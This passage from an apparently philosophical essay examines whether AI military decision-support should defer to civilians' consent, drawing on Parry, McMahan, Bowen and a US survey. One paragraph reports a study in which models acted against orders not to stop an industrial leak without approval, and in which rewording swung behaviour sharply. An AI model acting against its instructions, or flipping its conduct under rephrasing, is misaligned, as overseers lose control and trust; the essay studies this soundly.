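Spizzirri explains that a system can hold many conflicting values, but when it acts, it has to pick one option. It can weight the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Asking a person is usually best for a decision about killing, but it doesn't work if the system makes thousands of recommendations and the person has no time to consider them.

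Even a developer who wanted a system to act on one country's norm might not succeed. Libert and colleagues tested nine leading models in three situations where the model had to act or hold back. In one, it had orders not to stop an industrial leak without approval. Rewording a situation without changing any morally relevant fact changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points, and no model behaved coherently in all three situations. None of the situations was military, but rephrasing a military planner's request might likewise make a system act on a different norm from the one its developer specified.

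It can be hard to tell whether decision-support software is describing public opinion or acting on it, because a person gives the final order. A system that reports American opinion in a note beside the options is describing it. If the system uses the same figures to rank the air strike above the raid, it is already acting on them, and the planner may see only the ranking.

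## Should AI defer to the people who would bear the harm?

A system that follows the norms of the planner's country leaves out the views of the ten people above the command post. Deferring to the affected population would include their views and those of the people the strike would protect. Philosophers disagree about how much moral difference consent makes, and asking the residents of the apartment block would reveal the attack.

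### Having a say and accepting a risk

Fung and Gray (2024) state in *The All-Affected Principle* that people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argues that this is also the best reason for letting people who share a territory make decisions together, since their actions usually affect one another. An air strike across a border, however, affects people who don't share a territory with those who decide on it.

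Taken seriously, the all-affected principle would give a say to a very wide range of people. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who could vote, although there would still be limits on what they could vote about. A rival principle gives a say only to people who are subject to the law in question. It would probably include the planner's fellow citizens and leave out the residents. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties with this rival principle and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

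Having a say in a decision gives a person only some influence over it, and others can outvote them. A narrower idea is that people control the risks to their own lives. A patient may refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons, and a doctor who gives it anyway does wrong even if it saves the patient's life. No majority can overrule that refusal, but the patient can't refuse on behalf of another patient. Most philosophical work on consent to force starts from this narrower idea.

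### Refusing a rescue

Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, imagines a man in a lift whose enemy is sawing through the cable. A passer-by could shoot the attacker, but the man in the lift is committed to non-violence and refuses the rescue. Many philosophers think this refusal means the passer-by must not shoot.

If five people are in the lift and four of them refuse, it seems fine to shoot, because the fifth wants to live and the others have no right to decide that for him. The philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman doubt that any group has such "normative dominion over its members".

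In *Humanitarian intervention, consent, and proportionality* (2009), Jeff McMahan agrees that a single victim can refuse a rescue. But in a war to save a foreign population, he thinks the usual conditions for a just war, especially proportionality, already cover everything a consent requirement is meant to ensure, since some victims will always want help and others will be children too young to refuse it. *Revolution and Intervention* names several other prominent philosophers who think that a war meeting the usual conditions is permissible whether or not its intended beneficiaries welcome it. McMahan allows that consent may matter when interveners can't be sure they are right, since their motives may mislead them.

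Parry accepts both verdicts about the lift but rejects McMahan's conclusion. He argues that people control how others may use their good to justify harm, so if I refuse your help, you can no longer justify hurting someone on the grounds that it would benefit me. This makes no difference in the lift with five people, because saving one willing person is enough to justify killing a guilty attacker.

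Suppose, though, that the passer-by has only a grenade, which will also kill an innocent bystander. If all five want to be rescued, killing one bystander to save them may be proportionate. If four refuse, only the fifth person's rescue can be weighed against the bystander's death, and that isn't enough to justify it. Consent therefore matters because it determines whose rescue counts when judging proportionality. Most wars kill bystanders, so on this view consent matters in most wars.

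The awkward consequence is that if it takes five willing people to justify the grenade and one refuses, the passer-by must let all five die, even though the other four are willing. Parry argues that the fifth person has no duty to consent for the sake of the rest. In Parry's example, a runaway trolley is heading for four people. A rescuer could divert it and kill one bystander, but may do so only to save at least five. A man named Barry could walk onto the track and become the fifth, but it would be absurd to tell him that he had a reason to do this. The claims of the four are already outweighed by the bystander's, and using them again to demand a fifth person would count them twice.

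This is a good argument about Barry, who is safe where he stands, but it is less convincing about someone who is already in the lift and could save four people just by not objecting. The objection also tends to leave out the bystander, who will live if the fifth person refuses, and this counts in Parry's favour.

### Nobody can waive a neighbour's rights

Consent can also reduce the weight of a harm. In *Intervention and Consent*, Parry (2025) argues that a risk should count for less if a bystander willingly accepts it.

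A person who consents to being harmed waives only their own right. *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent* (Bowen, 2021) describes a trolley that will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track where two people are standing. Suppose that killing one person to save five is permissible, but killing two is not. If one of the two agrees to die, the rescuer may turn the trolley, because doing so overrides only the other person's right, which is as strong as before. If both refuse, a vote among the five cannot replace their consent.

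In the apartment block example, suppose destroying the command post would prevent shelling that would kill 50 people in the town, and that an attacker must save at least five people for every bystander killed. Parry uses this ratio only for illustration, and the legal rule weighs military advantage rather than lives saved. To keep the sums simple, the count entirely excludes townspeople who refuse protection and residents who accept the risk.

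| Case | Rescued people who count | Deaths that count | Rescues needed | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody refuses or accepts | 50 | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| One townsperson refuses | 49 | 10 | 50 | No |
| One townsperson refuses and one resident accepts | 49 | 9 | 45 | Yes |
| All ten residents refuse | 50 | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| The strike would save 100 people, and half of them refuse | 50 | 10 | 50 | Yes |

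In the fourth row, deferring to the residents does not protect them. Their refusal changes nothing, because the count already includes their deaths in full. Only their acceptance can change the count, and that makes the strike easier to justify. When I refuse help, I stop others from acting for my own good, but the attacker is acting for the town's good, so the residents' refusal does not rule out the strike.

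Refusal matters more if the attack is for the residents' own sake, as when the attackers have come to free their city from an occupier. Some philosophers, including McMahan, think that people who stand to gain from a rescue may have to bear more of its risks than bystanders do, which would favour the air strike over the raid. Bowen thinks rescuers may put more risk on such people than on themselves only if those people consent, and should treat anyone who refuses like a bystander. Eggert, in *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention*, doubts that standing to benefit matters at all when the benefit is just protection from a wrong. That seems right, since people whom an occupier mistreats don't owe it to their rescuers to accept extra danger in return for what they should have had anyway.

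### Do Americans care about local consent?

Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026), in *A Matter of Principle*, tested whether these ideas influence the public. They told 3,360 American adults that the government of Esor, the fictional country from Dill and Schubiger's earlier study, was threatening an ethnic minority called the Braam with ethnic cleansing, and that the United States might intervene to protect them. In a conjoint experiment, each person compared five pairs of intervention plans. Four features varied at random: how many Braam supported the plan, how many Braam civilians it would harm, how many ethnic-majority civilians it would harm, and its chance of success.

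The table shows how much each change altered the chance that people would choose a plan, in percentage points.

| Change in the plan | Effect |
|---|---|
| Almost all the Braam support it, not almost none | +19 |
| 95% chance of success, not 50% | +19 |
| About 2,000 civilian casualties among the Braam, not none | −24 |
| About 2,000 civilian casualties in the ethnic majority, not none | −22 |

Support rose steadily with local consent and didn't jump when consent passed 50%, so people were not applying a majority rule. Consent mattered about equally to men and women and to Democrats and Republicans, which is unusual in this field. The parties were far apart on bombing an Iranian city, for example.

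Dill and colleagues wanted to know whether people valued consent in itself or took it as a sign that the plan would go well. If it was only a sign, consent should have mattered more for risky or bloody plans, but it didn't. Consent also raised support for plans with no expected civilian casualties. They conclude that Americans care about consent on principle.

The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests. "Costless" plans could still have only a 50% chance of success, and there were just 527 observations of plans with no casualties and a 95% chance of success. Among these, consent made no significant difference to which plan people chose, although they rated a plan significantly higher when almost all the Braam supported it. Participants might also have expected a welcome intervention to lead to a more stable peace, which was not among the four features. So the experiment shows that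 consent has its own influence on Americans, but it has the least data on the plans that would best isolate the principle.

The experiment also tested only the consent of the people the intervention would rescue. Up to 2,000 people in the ethnic majority might be casualties too, and the researchers didn't tell respondents what that group wanted. The residents of the apartment block are in the majority's position unless the attackers have come to free them. Americans may care as much about the wishes of people who would bear the harm and get nothing from it, but this experiment didn't test that. Even if it had, public opinion couldn't show that the principle is correct, as the researchers point out.

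### The residents, the town and the soldiers

The strike affects the residents, the people of the shelled town, and the three soldiers who would die in the raid. Parry explains why it is hard to decide who should have a say. If everyone in the target country has a say, so do the people committing the abuses. Giving only the victims a say leaves out bystanders who may lose their homes or lives. If everyone affected has a say, the group includes people in other countries.

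Leaving out wrongdoers' views is risky in a planning system. Parry notes that people can define "perpetrators" broadly enough to include those who support or profit from the abuses. A planner could use that definition to disregard any resident who favours the enemy. A system should follow the law's narrower test and exclude only people taking a direct part in the fighting.

Both the residents and the town therefore have a claim to be heard, though their stakes aren't equal. Angell and Huseby discuss a rule that would give people more voting weight the more a decision affects them, but this would not save the residents. Suppose 5,000 people live in the town and each has a 1% chance of dying if the shelling continues. If votes are weighted by risk of death, the ten residents have a combined weight of 10 and the town has 50, so the town wins five to one. A fair vote between the people who would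 die and the people who would be safer can still approve the killing, so the residents need rights that a vote can't remove.

The residents may also disagree among themselves. An old man on the third floor might accept the danger to get rid of the post, while the family next door does not. Bombing the post would endanger them all. Small children can't consent, so unanimous acceptance is impossible in a block where they live.

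They may also be speaking under threat. A resident with enemy officers downstairs may be afraid to agree to the strike, and armed groups that want outside help may bully people into asking for it. Parry adds the harder case of people who reject rescue because their rulers have taught them that they deserve no better. Ignoring their refusal is disrespectful, but so is leaving them to suffer because of it.

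The townspeople might want the whole block flattened. They can accept risks to themselves, as many Ukrainians did when they rejected concessions to Russia no matter how many Ukrainian lives would be lost, but they can't accept risks on the residents' behalf. A system with a legal minimum would refuse the request anyway. The law also limits what people can give up for themselves. Under Article 8 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, civilians in enemy hands cannot renounce the rights it gives them, which is sensible because their captors could pressure them to do so.

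### Finding out in time

Asking the residents about the strike would warn the command post. If the post is directing an assault tonight, there is also no time to survey them.

Parry is more hopeful about longer crises, because smartphones help outsiders reach people whom a government is trying to silence. The philosopher Allen Buchanan proposes that interveners first impose a ceasefire and then ask people who can now speak freely whether the intervention should continue. That could work for a peacekeeping mission but not for a single air strike.

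Interveners could also consult stand-ins for the people who would bear the harm. Parry's candidates include a sample of the population, emigrants, and people elsewhere who have been through something similar, such as those interviewed for the Red Cross's *People on War* surveys. The survey answers were too sensitive to wording and sampling to represent ten particular people. Emigrants can be even worse stand-ins. According to Dill and colleagues, no reliable polls existed in Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Some exile groups favoured the invasion, while almost nobody in neighbouring countries did. Dick Cheney, the US vice president, nevertheless predicted that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators.

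Another option is to estimate what people would say if someone could ask them. Parry discusses Massimo Renzo's argument that a community's values and traditions can guide this kind of hypothetical consent. A language model could produce such an estimate in seconds, which armies might find very attractive. But a planner would use the estimate to justify killing the residents for the sake of other people, whereas a doctor who guesses an unconscious patient's wishes does so to treat that patient. The model may also give a different estimate when asked in another language. A figure such as "62% of residents would accept the strike" would look like evidence of consent even though no resident had agreed to anything.

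### Three forms of deference

A veto on added risk would let residents refuse any danger beyond that of the safest feasible way to carry out the mission. In this case they could refuse the air strike but not the raid. Since nobody can ask them, a developer would have to make the system assume they refuse the strike and recommend the raid whenever it was feasible. If no raid was possible, the veto would no longer apply, so the enemy couldn't use it to shield the post from every attack. The main objection is that soldiers are affected too. Under an unlimited veto, the system would recommend the raid no matter how many soldiers would die, even to spare one resident a small extra risk.

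Giving weight to people's refusal or acceptance in the proportionality judgement would follow Parry's method, treating people as individuals and giving no group power over another. However, a system would need a ratio between lives saved and lives lost, and experts don't agree on one. It would also need to know who has refused and who has accepted. A mistake about a townsperson's refusal could cost lives in the town, and a mistake about a resident's acceptance would remove an unwilling person from the count. Article 51 doesn't discount the deaths of civilians who are willing to die, so a system with a legal minimum could use this weight only to call for more restraint.

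A developer or an army would consult people earlier, when writing the system's rules. People who have lived under air strikes could say how much warning they want, how much extra danger soldiers should accept and how an army should make amends. Many of the Afghans interviewed in Kabul already had clear views on an army's precautions. Renzo suggests communities should record their wishes about intervention before a crisis, for instance in treaties, and consultation would apply the same idea to software.

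| Objection | Veto on added risk | Weight in proportionality | Consultation on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected disagree | Survives, though one refusal overrides those who accept | Survives, because each person counts separately | Survives in part, because someone must still choose between the answers |
| They speak under threat | Survives as a presumption of refusal | Fails if it relies on acceptance | Survives if people can answer in safety |
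| They want harsher action than the law allows | Survives, because a veto can only restrain | Survives only with a legal minimum | Survives only with a legal minimum |
| There is no time to ask | Survives as a presumption | Fails | Survives |

Consultation holds up best against the practical objections, partly because it is the least ambitious option. It can't authorise the death of any particular resident, and a company could hold the meetings and ignore what it heard. Residents' answers would be harder to ignore if the company published them, along with its reasons for departing from them.

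It could also fix the worst fault of the veto. Residents of bombed cities, people from shelled towns and soldiers could say how much danger an army should accept to spare a civilian, and the developer could use their answers to limit the presumption in favour of the raid. They would probably not agree on a number, but the people who live under the bombs would at least have helped to set it. They have no say in the casualty cut-offs that armies use now.
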